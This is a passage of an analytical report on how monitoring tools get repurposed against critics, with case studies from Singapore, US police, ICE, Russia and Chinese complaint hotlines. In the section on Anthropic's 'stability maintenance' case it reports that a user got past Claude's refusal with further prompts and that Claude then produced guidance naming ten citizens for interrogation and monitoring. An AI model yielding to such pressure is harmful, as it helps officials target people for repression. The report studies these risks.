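The theories differ on causes, but the changes they describe follow a few routes. A system can acquire a new user, or its existing users can find a new purpose for it. Someone can add data or link it to another system. A new law or government can also change what officials may do with it, in which case users don't have to think of a new use. In the United States, prescription monitoring databases, which hold records from pharmacists and doctors, began as tools for prescribers. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* recounts how state laws then explicitly opened them to law enforcement, and in many places they now serve criminal investigations.

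| Route | Example | Question about the city's system |
|---|---|---|
| New user | European police forces gain the ability to search one another's DNA databases | Who, besides the named departments, can log in, request the list or legally demand it? |
| New purpose | Bornholm's police use a database for serious crimes against burglars | What other problem could the present users solve with the list? |
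| New data or linkage | A new technique lets police add DNA from cigarette butts | What could staff match the account names against? |
| New law or government | American states open prescription databases to law enforcement | What could the next mayor do with everything the city has stored by then? |

A use often changes by several routes at once. In the Danish case, a new kind of data made a new purpose possible, and the new law came only after the practice was routine. A vendor who waits for a change in the law may therefore react years late.

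### Police access to Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore's TraceTogether programme shows how a public promise about a system's purpose can fail even when its designers have tried hard to protect privacy. It began in March 2020 as a phone app for tracing COVID-19 infections, and the government later handed out small tokens for the same purpose. Both used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which devices had been nearby. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the data was "only used for contact tracing", the South China Morning Post reported.

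The design supported that promise. TraceTogether did not record anyone's location. It stored encrypted records on the user's device and deleted them after 25 days. Balakrishnan (2021) later reminded parliament, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, that the government had published the code. But section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted TraceTogether. The police could therefore require a person to hand over the phone or the token.

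Balakrishnan told parliament that he had not read section 20 when he made the promise, and that his enthusiasm for the technology had blindsided him. In late October 2020 a member of the public asked him if he was sure the police could not use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and told him that the police could, and had already asked for it once. He then spent weeks discussing with cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data, according to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site.

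Meanwhile, the government was pressing people to join, and in November it linked the next easing of restrictions to 70 per cent of the population signing up. Participation rose from around 50 per cent to that level in about two weeks in December, according to the opposition leader, Pritam Singh (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*. The people who joined that month did so before the promise had been corrected.

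The public learned of the police power on 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan, a junior minister, answered a question from a member of parliament (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the police would use the data only for very serious offences. He conceded that this limit was not in the legislation and depended on police discretion (Singh, 2021, *Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)*).

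After a public outcry, the government put the limit into law in February. The law overrode other legislation and restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, according to the digital ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Singh would have preferred that the data be used only for contact tracing, but his party supported the bill because it gave the police much less access than section 20 did.

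During the debate, several members asked for more police access, for example to investigate molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help with such cases but refused to widen access (Tan, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). He said that the police had asked for the data only once, over a killing in May 2020, and had learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

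The disclosure seems to have done little harm to participation. In the following month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined. By late February close to nine in ten eligible residents had the app or a token, according to The Nation's *Contact tracing process shortened with almost 90% of Singapore residents using TraceTogether* (2021). These figures are weak evidence of trust, though, because the government had made normal life depend on signing up, and Singh mentioned people who turned Bluetooth off as soon as they entered a building.

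The government ended the programme in January 2024 and deleted the data, except for records connected with the May 2020 murder. The police will keep those indefinitely in case of legal challenges to the conviction or sentence, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

Whether this was function creep is debatable. Balakrishnan pointed out that the police could demand phone and bank records under the same power, so one could argue that the system never changed and only the minister's description of it was wrong. But residents had agreed to the use he described. To them, evidence in a murder trial was a different kind of use, and they had no chance to discuss it beforehand, which comes close to Koops's definition of function creep.

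The police were investigating a killing, and none of the seven categories covers criticism of the government, so this was not repression. But the original power, to demand any data for any criminal investigation, was much broader. In a country where organising a protest without a permit is a crime, it would also cover the organisers' phones.

Anyone who read section 20 in March 2020 could have predicted that the police would be able to get the data. A member of the public even guessed the type of crime. The team had focused on what the software would collect and overlooked who could lawfully demand it. Balakrishnan said that the words "subject to prevailing legislation" would have avoided the dispute. That caveat would have made the promise accurate without protecting anyone's data. A vendor that wants to protect people's data as well as itself would need a lawyer to list everyone who can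 compel the city to hand over its complaint records, and would then store less.

### What the theories can predict

With these theories, a vendor can name the routes open to a particular product and recognise some warning signs. One is a customer who can't say which other agencies have a right to the data. Another is staff who adopt a practice first and ask for a rule later, as the Danish police did. A third is a request to extend a system for a cause that hardly anyone opposes, because it is hard to refuse and makes the next request easier to justify. Singapore's government did refuse such a request, so even a clear sign doesn't settle what will happen.

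None of the theories predicts how quickly a use will spread or when. Bøge and Lauritsen write that surveillance creeps only when the people, laws and techniques involved are adequately aligned, but they offer no way to measure alignment in advance, so any outcome can be explained afterwards by whether the alignment was adequate. Determinism more boldly predicts that a use will spread unless something stops it, but not when. Bornholm's police found their new use within months of the Danish database's launch, and Singapore's police made their request within about seven months of the app's launch. These cases are a reason to schedule the first review early, but two are too few to establish a typical interval.

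Nobody can calculate from the published cases how often uses change, because scholars and journalists chose cases in which the use had changed or threatened to. They have much less to write about when a database serves its original purpose for twenty years and then closes. To measure the rate, a researcher would have to list systems with the uses for which their developers sold them, then follow every system, including those whose uses never changed.

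## Comparing the product with monitoring tools already sold to governments

A vendor can still learn from the published cases how customers turn a monitoring product against their critics. To compare its product with an older one, the vendor needs to know what the sellers first called the older product, who bought it, how a government came to buy it, and what technical changes were needed, if any. It also needs to know what the seller could have learned before selling to the government, and how outsiders found out how the product was used.

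In some of the cases, officials coerced people who opposed them. In others, officials only acquired the means to do so, or people still disagree about what the officials were doing. A vendor that treats all of these as proven repression will overestimate how much repression such products have caused.

### Geofeedia and the police

Geofeedia began in Chicago in 2011, when programmer Scott Mitchell found that he could collect public social media posts by location, to within about 15 feet, Built In Chicago reported. Users drew a shape on a map and saw recent posts from inside it. The company launched the product in May 2012 and pitched it to newsrooms for $1,450 a month, according to Poynter (2012). Its chief executive, Phil Harris, said he found several witnesses inside an Ohio school within 30 seconds of learning of a shooting there.

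By 2013 a crime commission in Detroit was also using Geofeedia, to follow posts from 24 public schools and intervene with students who tended to post violent content. Geofeedia's clients included police departments, security companies, McDonald's and Dell. Columbia Journalism Review wrote in 2015 that news organisations were never the main customers.

In April 2015, protests and riots broke out in Baltimore after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died of injuries suffered in police custody. Geofeedia called his death an "opportunity" when it contacted the Baltimore County police, according to the Brennan Center for Justice (2020). The company later turned the episode into a promotional case study, described in Technical.ly's *Police worked with social media company to track protestors during unrest* (2016). Geofeedia's staff drew perimeters around key places, set up alerts and forwarded posts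 to a detective's team. The police also used face recognition to find people with outstanding warrants and arrest them "directly from the crowd", though CBS News attributed this account of the arrests to the company. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the arrests appalling "if that's true".

The product needed little change for this use. The same search found both witnesses to a shooting and people at a protest, and a Reuters editor had already used it to cover the May Day protests of 2012. Face recognition was added. The search missed most posts because few people attach a location to what they write, but the police evidently found the rest useful. When a researcher collected more than 200,000 tweets for Columbia Journalism Review, fewer than four in a thousand had a location.

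The public learned about the monitoring because the ACLU asked 63 Californian police departments, sheriffs and district attorneys for their records. According to the ACLU of California's *Police Use of Social Media Surveillance Software is Escalating*, 20 of those that replied had acquired social media surveillance tools, and none produced a policy limiting their use. Geofeedia described unions and activist groups as "overt threats" in its marketing. One of its representatives suggested that the San Jose police watch the protests in Ferguson, Missouri. The San Jose police used the software to monitor South Asian, Muslim and Sikh protesters within days of acquiring it.

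The companies that supplied the posts had also failed to notice how their data was being used. Facebook had given Geofeedia a feed intended for media companies and brands, as Cagle (2016) reported in *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product*. Twitter had long banned the sale of its data for surveillance and added further contract terms in February 2016, but that July Geofeedia was still advertising its product to a district attorney's office as a way to monitor protests. Facebook and Instagram cut off its access in September, after hearing from the ACLU, and Twitter did so on the day the ACLU published its findings. Geofeedia then laid off 31 of its 60 employees, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA-backed firm that aided police surveillance axes staff*.

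Harris replied that Geofeedia had "clear policies and guidelines" to stop customers from inappropriately identifying people by race, religion or political belief, among other things. He also pointed out in the statement, which Motherboard printed in *Facebook, Instagram, Twitter Block Tool For Cops To Surveil You*, that the software had helped responders after Hurricane Matthew. He later said that the firm was not "created to impact civil liberties". Its early history supports that claim, but its sales emails make it hard to believe that the policies did much to prevent misuse.

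The records prove that police monitored protesters, but people dispute whether this was repression. The arrests in Baltimore were coercive, but the officers had warrants and parts of the crowd were violent. The detective in the case study also said that officers had intercepted school pupils carrying rocks and bottles. The details of the arrests come from an advertisement. Whatever the police intend, people may stay away from protests if they know that officers scan the crowd for people with old warrants.

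Geofeedia's managers didn't need to predict that police would monitor protests, because their own staff were recommending it. The vendor of a complaint detector should therefore read its sales team's emails as well as its product description. If a salesperson has told a mayor's office that the morning list will help it "get ahead of troublemakers", the vendor already knows how the office might use it.

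### Zignal Labs and a customer's other contracts

Zignal Labs sells a platform for following what people write online. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants in the United States, forecast that it would buy the platform. HigherGov's *Zignal* (2025) reproduces the forecast. Part of it reads like a brochure for a company's publicity department, describing "social media analytics solutions" that help customers see who is talking about them. The rest covers the needs of ICE's investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations, which wanted more accurate open-source research and "locational data".

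ICE agreed to pay $5.7 million over five years for Zignal's product, according to procurement records that Schwenk (2025) reviewed for *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*. The Pentagon and the Israeli military already used the product. In a pamphlet quoted in Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025), Zignal says that it analyses more than eight billion posts a day and helps law enforcement to "detect and respond to threats with greater clarity and speed".

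ICE bought licences for an existing product, so the most visible change was that an agency with the power to arrest people would read the results. A reporter found the contract soon after ICE signed it, before there was much use to report, so critics were responding to what ICE could do with the platform. Roth's *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon* quotes Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, calling it an "assault" on democracy and free speech. He may turn out to be right, but the contract is evidence only of what ICE could do.

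Better evidence of ICE's intentions appeared in December 2026, in documents that The Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained. ICE planned to watch "all social media activities" in real time and wanted contractors to supply daily summaries of "negative references to ICE", as Wilkins (2026) recounts in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*. ICE said the purpose was to identify threats and dangerous activities that could disrupt its lawful work.

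The request is much broader than that purpose. In effect, ICE was asking for a tool to detect complaints about itself. Someone who writes that ICE agents were rude to his neighbour, for example, has made a negative reference to ICE but hasn't threatened anybody.

These documents don't show that ICE used Zignal's platform in this way. It hired another contractor, Amivero, on an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). But one of the two units that ICE assigned to the monitoring was Homeland Security Investigations, the branch that had wanted Zignal. A vendor that reads only its own contract would miss this connection. Before selling the morning list to a city, the vendor could spend an afternoon reading what else the city has asked contractors to supply.

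### S2T and the profiling of users in Iran and the Gulf

S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a firm founded in 2002, calls its business open-source intelligence, which usually means gathering information that is already public. *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023), published by the journalism network Forbidden Stories in February 2023, describes a much less innocent business, based on a 93-page brochure that hackers had taken from the Colombian military. The brochure offered fake accounts for befriending targets, automated phishing to install malware on their devices, and advertising data for tracking their movements. A cover letter to Colombian military intelligence listed "anti-government activists" among the malicious groups that the tools could help fight. One diagram showed operators starting with a "database of known activists" and picking people to investigate further.

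It is less certain who bought the product. A Colombian reseller confirmed that it had sent a proposal in 2021 but said the army hadn't hired it. Trade records suggest an S2T subsidiary shipped something to Bangladesh's military intelligence agency around the end of that year, which makes the agency a probable client. S2T did not respond to Forbidden Stories' requests for comment.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that it had banned an account in June for building a commercial surveillance platform. It attributed the activity to S2T or someone acting on its behalf. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operators gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for the writers' location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each answer. The platform sorted people into six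 groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. It also divided diaspora users into supporters and opponents of the government.

Compared with what the brochure described, the product was technically new in using a general-purpose model to sort posts. The operators could ask it to infer political leanings from ordinary posts, much as the city's vendor could ask for complaints about the water.

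Many of the other parts would fit an ordinary marketing product, since companies also sort their audiences into groups and receive briefings on how each group feels. But the platform's briefings were written in formal Arabic, in the style of government reports, and recommended counternarratives. The operators had also created more than 255 fake accounts. Counternarratives and fake accounts would not help anyone understand customers, so a supplier who saw them would have good reason to stop.

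This case shows a capacity for repression but doesn't show that any took place. Anthropic found the platform while it was being piloted and saw no evidence that anyone had used its later stages, such as infiltrating private groups, against real targets. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) also says Anthropic detected the platform before it became operational. Anthropic thought the customers were probably in the Gulf but didn't name any.

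S2T was offering its tools to a customer with a record of using similar ones against the press, and that record suggests what might have followed. In 2018 and 2019, Colombian military intelligence used another company's monitoring tool to profile dozens of journalists. One reporter who investigated the military's surveillance found a note on his car with a picture of a coffin. Journalists at one outlet stopped signing their articles after learning of the profiling, and some left the profession.

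The brochure had named activists as targets, so a reader could have anticipated this use without a theory of function creep. By 2026, anyone considering supplying S2T could have found Forbidden Stories' article by searching for the firm's name. But a company that offers a model to millions of users may not know which firm is behind an account, and may have to infer it from how the account is used.

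### Ring's search for lost dogs

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, offers a feature called Search Party. When someone reports a lost dog, it searches footage from neighbours' outdoor cameras for a match. If it finds one, the camera's owner decides whether to share the clip. Ring advertised the feature during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and many viewers objected that a network that can find a dog could also find a person. Ring replied that Search Party can't process human biometrics, such as faces.

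Software that matches dogs doesn't recognise people unless someone adds to the model or replaces it. But Ring already sold a separate feature that recognises familiar faces, so the company wouldn't have to develop that ability from scratch. The network of cameras in thousands of streets is harder to build, and the search for dogs gives people a reason to join it.

This dispute is about a possible future use, and Amazon sells the feature to households, not governments. The objection shows that ordinary viewers can watch a short advertisement and see how the feature could be repurposed, but not that anyone will repurpose it that way. The camera network is a useful comparison for the city's vendor because the network and the collection of posts may both outlast the purposes for which people accepted them.

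### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) makes a more systematic comparison of six AI systems. It follows each one through ten stages, from the original idea through procurement, design, testing and launch to its current state. The systems are Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, police vans with face recognition in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, the Israeli military's Lavender targeting system, a policing platform in China's Xinjiang region, and the Moscow metro's Sfera face-recognition system.

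The researchers found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected the features to differ significantly between the two. Officials connected police systems to records from other parts of government. Laws had gaps or exempted the police. Operators skipped the checks meant to restrain them. Lavender's analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, and American officers gave vague reasons for searching Flock's database. Some systems also singled out protected groups, either deliberately, as with the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, or through bias, as in Amsterdam.

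Sfera comes closest to a harmless product turned against critics. Moscow's authorities introduced it as a modern way for passengers to pay their fares. By 2022, according to reports Sania and colleagues cite, the police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. Other residents who had protested before said police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when they hadn't yet done anything. This is repression under any of the definitions given earlier. The system drew on passport and local government records, and a 2022 Russian law exempted law enforcement from the limits on biometric data.

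The Xinjiang platform shows that the quality of the AI may matter little. The platform collects data with advanced computer vision, but investigators found that simple rules, not machine learning, determined whom to detain.

The type of government still matters, including to a vendor choosing its customers. Sania and colleagues compared which features the systems had, not how much harm they caused. The systems in Amsterdam and Xinjiang both had features that worried the researchers, but Amsterdam's officials tested a biased system and abandoned it, while Xinjiang's officials used theirs for mass detention.

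The comparison also provides less evidence about harmless labels than its size suggests, because only one of the six systems, Sfera, had an everyday purpose. Officials justified four of the others on grounds of public safety or law enforcement from the start, and the welfare-fraud detector was also meant to catch people. Sania and colleagues sensibly advise developers to design their systems on the assumption that governments may repurpose them.

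### Uses that someone stopped

Public opposition has stopped some monitoring projects. In Fresno, California, the police used MediaSonar, a tool whose makers boasted that it could identify "threats to public safety" by monitoring hashtags such as #BlackLivesMatter. After activists and the ACLU exposed this in 2015, the police rolled the programme back under pressure from a coalition of residents. In nearby Santa Clara County, another coalition defeated a plan to buy a device that tracks mobile phones. The county then adopted an ordinance requiring transparency and oversight for all surveillance technology.

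The ACLU is the source for both episodes, and it had reason to emphasise the success of the Fresno campaign because it took part. The episodes still show that a bad use doesn't have to become permanent. In Fresno, the opposition succeeded only after people found out what the police had bought, so a vendor that agrees to keep a contract secret removes that check.

Amsterdam dropped its welfare-fraud detector, SlimmeCheck, for a different reason. The city tested it in a pilot and published the results. Audits found bias, and the evaluation showed that the software performed worse than the existing process. Nobody had repurposed it, so this isn't a case of function creep being prevented, but the same method could work against it. If the city and its vendor agree beforehand on what would count as failure, officials can withdraw the product later with less embarrassment. For a complaint detector,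 any request for the list from someone who doesn't do repairs could count as failure.

Other changes in how a tool is used are discussed but never made, and almost nobody records them. After a series of shootings in Oceanside, California, journalists at a local newspaper discussed saving Geofeedia searches to get a "feel" for how the community was reacting. That would have shifted their use of the tool from looking for witnesses to monitoring a town's mood. They didn't do it, and the idea is known only because one of them mentioned it to Poynter.

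### Hindsight and selection

Hindsight bias makes the warnings in these cases look clearer than they were, because readers already know how the cases ended. In Poynter's 2012 article, the May Day protests take up part of one sentence, and the rest covers subjects such as a school fire, tornado damage in Texas and basketball games. Readers who know about Baltimore will notice the protests at once, but in 2012 they could as easily have predicted that the product would be used for sports photography.

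A vendor can correct for this by using only documents from before the sale and asking what else they would have led a reasonable person to expect. It can also give the file to a colleague who doesn't know the outcome. The colleague would almost certainly notice a brochure that lists activists alongside terrorists, though they might well miss the May Day protests.

These cases also have the same selection bias as the published cases of function creep, and rights groups add to the bias by publishing the worst documents they find. Geofeedia claimed about 500 law enforcement and public safety clients in 2016, and the ACLU's articles name three places where police used it to monitor protests: San Jose, Oakland and Baltimore. The cases show that police have used newsroom software for surveillance, but we can't use them to estimate what share of customers did so. The ACLU had requested records from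 only 63 agencies, all in California, and some monitoring may have left no record.

Selection can also make an ordinary feature look like a warning sign. Suppose that 1,000 cities buy complaint detectors and ten of them go after critics. All ten had stored account names, so a reporter who studies those ten will notice the names every time. But suppose that 700 of the other 990 cities had stored names too. The share of cities with stored names that went after critics is then:

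10 / (10 + 700) ≈ 1.4 per cent

Of all 1,000 cities, 1 per cent went after critics, so knowing that a customer stores names does little to help the vendor judge whether it is dangerous. But none of the cities that left names out went after critics, which is useful because the vendor can leave them out of the product.

Sania and colleagues' study has the same limitation. They chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that had enough published about them in English, and they left it to later research to study the features that might prevent harm. They can therefore show that linked databases and weak oversight are present where harm occurs, but not how often they are present where it doesn't. They warn against generalising from their six cases.

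Even so, the vendor can learn something from asking whether each seller was surprised or had ignored a warning. A warning is information that the seller had, or could have got with modest effort, before the harmful use. A surprise depends on something that had not happened yet or that only the customer knew. Most cases contain some of each:

| Case | What the evidence shows | Warning available beforehand | What would still have been a surprise |
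|---|---|---|---|
| Geofeedia | Police monitored protesters; whether this was repression is contested | The company's own staff recommended monitoring protests | Which protests, and when |
| Zignal Labs | Capacity | The buyer could arrest people and wanted location data | Whether ICE would use this platform against critics, which is still unknown |
| S2T | Capacity, at the pilot stage | The brochure named activists as targets | That a general-purpose model would do the sorting |
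| Ring's Search Party | A contested prediction | Viewers objected to the advertisement | Whether anyone will extend the search to people |
| Sfera | Repression | Links to passport and local government records, if they existed at launch | Whom the police would detain first |

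## Examining who acts on the output, with citizen complaints in China as the example

Most of the warning signs in these cases were about the buyer, and few were visible in the software itself. A vendor can learn a lot by asking who will act on the output and what they want from it. Citizen complaints in China are a good test because officials there invite complaints on an enormous scale, sort them with software and fix many of the problems, while other officials, sometimes in the same city, use complaints to find people they want to stop. The institution that receives the output often determines which purpose the system serves, though some of the evidence is more mixed.

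### Complaints as a public service

In most Chinese cities, residents can call the local government on 12345 to ask for advice, report a problem or make a suggestion. China's State Council (2021), the national cabinet, told local governments to merge nearly all their other non-emergency service lines into this number. People can also petition (xinfang), taking a grievance to higher authorities through official channels. Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, describe the petition office as a weak part of the bureaucracy. It can pass a complaint to another department but can't make that department act. Petitioners whose complaints aren't resolved sometimes appeal to officials above the local level, and some travel to Beijing.

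Beijing's 12345 hotline handled 24.195 million petitions and complaints in 2024, up 12.9 per cent from the year before. The city reported a resolution rate of 96.7 per cent and a satisfaction rate of 97 per cent (Beijing Municipal Government, *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released*, 2025). It also picked 13 common types of complaint for special attention, including parking near apartment blocks and traffic around schools, and said this led to 104 new policies.

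Soon Kueh reports in *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability* that many cities have added the Chinese language model DeepSeek to their hotlines since early 2025. The technology chief of Liaoning province's hotline said the model could read a complaint, identify its category and send it to the right department within seconds, a job that used to take ten minutes. The city in the running example wants much the same from its vendor.

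Beijing's figures come from the government they make look good, but independent research partly supports the picture they give. In *How institutionalized feedback works*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected 238,835 messages sent to the party secretaries of Chinese cities through a national message board in 2020 and 2021, as well as 793,119 messages from a local site in Wuhan. Users of the national board had to label each message as a complaint, a question, a suggestion, a request for help or an expression of thanks, and about 37 per cent were complaints. The researchers then checked whether each reply was concrete, meaning that it gave direct information or described an action.

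After adjusting for factors such as the message's length and topic, the city and its leader, they found that complaints had about 1.4 times the odds of other messages of getting a concrete reply. If another message had a 70 per cent chance of a concrete reply, a similar complaint would have about a 77 per cent chance. The difference was smaller in Wuhan, where the researchers analysed 157,221 messages from 2019. Complaints there were no more likely than other messages to end in a solution.

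On the national board, only 15 per cent of replies indicated that officials had resolved the problem. This probably understates how many problems were fixed, because a department may reply first and make the repair later. Beijing's 96.7 per cent resolution rate comes from a different channel and may count different things. Still, the gap is wide enough that a vendor should ask how a city calculates its resolution rate before accepting it.

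Hu and colleagues found one reason for such gaps when they analysed 861 online petitions in a district of a large city and interviewed officials and petitioners. Officials who handle petitions from the district's mobile app must reply within seven days or face discipline, whatever the reply says. One official explained that "completion" usually means his office has told petitioners the outcome, while "resolution" means it has met their demands. The district's annual completion rate was 91 per cent, but it resolved only 32.4 per cent of complaints about the environment. When residents asked the district to remove chemical plants emitting toxic gases, it replied that a rural housing project was on hold and thanked them for their support.

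Hu and colleagues call this "mechanical responsiveness", meaning that officials reply to satisfy their superiors, whether or not the replies help anyone. But the same district sent people to clear rubbish from a riverbank and told the resident within a week that they had done it. The service works when a problem is cheap to fix and one department can solve it, but is much less reliable when a solution needs money, several departments or an admission that the government was wrong.

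### Why officials want complaints and also fear them

People who live under an authoritarian government often hide their opinions, so its leaders have trouble finding out what is going wrong. From complaints, they can learn which services are failing and which local officials are misbehaving. The political scientist Minxin Pei told China Books Review (2024) that only about 3 per cent of what China's informants report concerns "enemy intelligence", such as a dissident's activities. The rest is about what is going on in society, and the government uses it to learn what trouble may be coming.

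Wang and colleagues conclude that officials favour complaints mainly to gather negative information and prevent unrest, but their figures support this only weakly. The complaints' negative tone accounted for 6.7 per cent of the effect, and signs of possible unrest for at most 3.3 per cent. Most of the effect remains unexplained, perhaps because counts of negative and protest-related words are crude measures of what officials worry about.

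They also argue that officials who depend on people to come forward have a reason to treat them well, since people who get nothing in return will stop complaining. Digital surveillance can give officials the same information without anyone volunteering it, which may weaken their reason to respond. A complaint detector that reads public posts works this way. The city in the example would learn about the brown water even if nobody on Mill Street trusted the city enough to call.

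Local officials fear complaints because one that spreads can damage their careers. In the district that Hu and colleagues studied, officials fail their assessment if they mishandle a case and cause a major "collective incident", a term that covers protests and strikes. After villagers in Wukan protested over land in 2011, many of the local officials involved were punished, according to Soon Kueh. A single petitioner can also cause trouble by telling a local official's superior something the official would prefer to keep quiet.

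This fear sometimes helps the people who complain. In June 2023, more than 30 migrant workers in the same district petitioned over unpaid wages, and the petition office found that the owner of the construction site owed money to more than 130. Officials classed the dispute as a serious collective conflict. The police told the owner that withholding wages without reason was illegal, and the petition office persuaded the workers to accept online mediation, partly to avoid a mass petition. The owner agreed to pay within ten days.

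In this case the police received information about a group of angry workers and helped them. But the workers had the law on their side, and somebody other than the government had to pay. When people complain that the government itself has demolished their homes, officials can only satisfy them by spending public money or admitting a mistake, and stopping the complaint may look easier.

### From grievances to lists of people

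Around 2017, the 12345 hotline in Yinchuan, a city in north-western China, began recording callers' emotions. In a little over three months, its staff classed 81,124 callers as mild, 5,864 as gloomy, 4,885 as irritated and 541 as "out of control", according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens’ Emotions*. The most distressed callers complained about noise, lost items, demolitions, traffic and water. The call centre's researchers wanted to pay more attention to irritated and out-of-control callers. They said this could help "stop terrible incidents from happening" and relieve people's extreme emotions.

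Such a record might be kept by a well-run helpline to call distressed people back, or by a police force to know whom to visit. The 541 callers were only 0.6 per cent of the total, so a small office could do either. Sixth Tone doesn't report that anyone punished a caller, and it isn't possible to tell from the record alone which purpose it served.

Much also depends on who can open the complaint record. In 2022, China's State Council ordered local governments to fully connect the 12345 government hotline and the 110 police line by the end of 2023 and give each access to the other's related data (*Govt hotline to better coordinate with police service*, 2022). The stated reason was to keep people who don't need the police from tying up police lines. In *China to further standardize, enhance 12345 hotline services* (2025), the State Council called for closer coordination between the two and a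 stronger hotline database. These orders don't establish what the police actually look at. But a vendor that supplies a Chinese hotline should assume that the police may receive its system's output, even if its contract mentions only the hotline.

In 2022, police in Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, bought software that was designed from the start to control petitioners. It scores how likely each petitioner is to travel to Beijing, based on their family and social relationships, past trips and personal circumstances. The procurement document requires the system to raise the risk level of people who have low social status or have been through a major tragedy. Officers can also record a petitioner's temperament, choosing from options such as "paranoid" and "short tempered". The New York Times found these details in documents from the surveillance publication IPVM, and its investigation also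 appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *‘An Invisible Cage’*.

Officials had been intercepting petitioners long before the new software. According to 2012 reports, men who were paid 200 yuan a day per petitioner stopped people on their way to Beijing and put some in unofficial jails. One member of a group seeking redress for a property fraud told The New York Times that in 2017 the authorities had stopped fellow petitioners in Shanghai before they could buy tickets. Zhang Yuqiao, who was 74 and had petitioned for most of his adult life over the torture of his parents, said officers came to his house whenever he turned off his phone. He couldn't tell whether the software had prompted the visits.

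Researchers in China have also proposed systems that would give earlier warnings. In February 2026, China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, described several patents. The Fujian Police Academy wants to feed sound sensors, cameras and official reports into an AI system that detects "potential mass incidents" as a crowd begins to form. A university in Chongqing designed a system to monitor petitioners. It would use microphones and face recognition to detect strong emotion when petitioners meet officials, and alert the police. It would also classify people as high risk if they were homeless, had been without steady work for over a year, or had spread inflammatory comments online more than three times in a month.

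In one patent, a Shenzhen company proposed using a model from Meta's Llama family to search social media for "negative sentiment", mainly to monitor natural disasters and urban infrastructure. China Media Project points out that the same design would work equally well for monitoring political unrest, a use that would be hard to recognise from the patent's label. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether all these systems will be fully deployed, so the patents are better evidence of what institutions want than of what they do.

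Such systems may also raise many false alarms. Wang and colleagues searched the messages in their study for 51 keywords common in posts about protests, and 41 per cent contained at least one. A police force that relied on these keywords would flag roughly two in every five messages sent to local leaders through an official website.

### Anthropic's "stability maintenance" case

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had banned a cluster of accounts it linked to city-level police and state security bodies in China. The accounts belonged to three connected operations, which were using Claude for "stability maintenance" (weiwen), the party-state's term for preventing and suppressing unrest and dissent.

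Anthropic links one operator to a city's cyber police. The operator used Claude's coding tool to collect material from websites, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The operation also tracked "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", an account that publishes protest footage and censored news from China. Anthropic also shows an image from a live test of a monitoring dashboard the operators were trying to build.

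In another operation, a police academy student asked Claude to turn source material into a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but the student got around the refusal with further prompts, and Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for what Chinese security bodies call "control". Officials were to stop some of them from petitioning, summon some for coercive interrogation, and closely monitor the movements and communications of others.

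A local state security bureau ran the third operation, which produced daily briefings on overseas dissidents and human rights organisations in official templates. The bureau wrote a manual on the procedure for colleagues, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. It also asked for details of events abroad, such as the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

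According to Anthropic, the operators in all three cases identified citizens who were likely to file official grievances, so that officials could intercept them beforehand. This goes further than detecting complaints, because the people on the list may not have complained yet. Much of the work was the same as in the city's system: collecting posts, sorting them and writing a daily summary. The difference in purpose is clear from the output, which included a column for whom to summon for interrogation. A water department would have no use for that information and couldn't act on it.

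Anthropic has strong evidence of what the operators asked for and what Claude produced, because Claude ran on Anthropic's own service. Outsiders can't fully check its judgement about who the operators were. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to the ten people, and a student's document might never have reached officers who would act on it. The case therefore shows that someone prepared a list for repression with a model that millions of people use for ordinary work, but not that officials used the list.

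The same report describes a separate operation with a more harmless-sounding label. A contractor, probably working for government clients, used Claude for "public opinion monitoring", a phrase that would also describe what Long Beach bought from Zencity. Claude processed from 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day, scored them by political sensitivity and wrote briefings for officials. Some briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could take.

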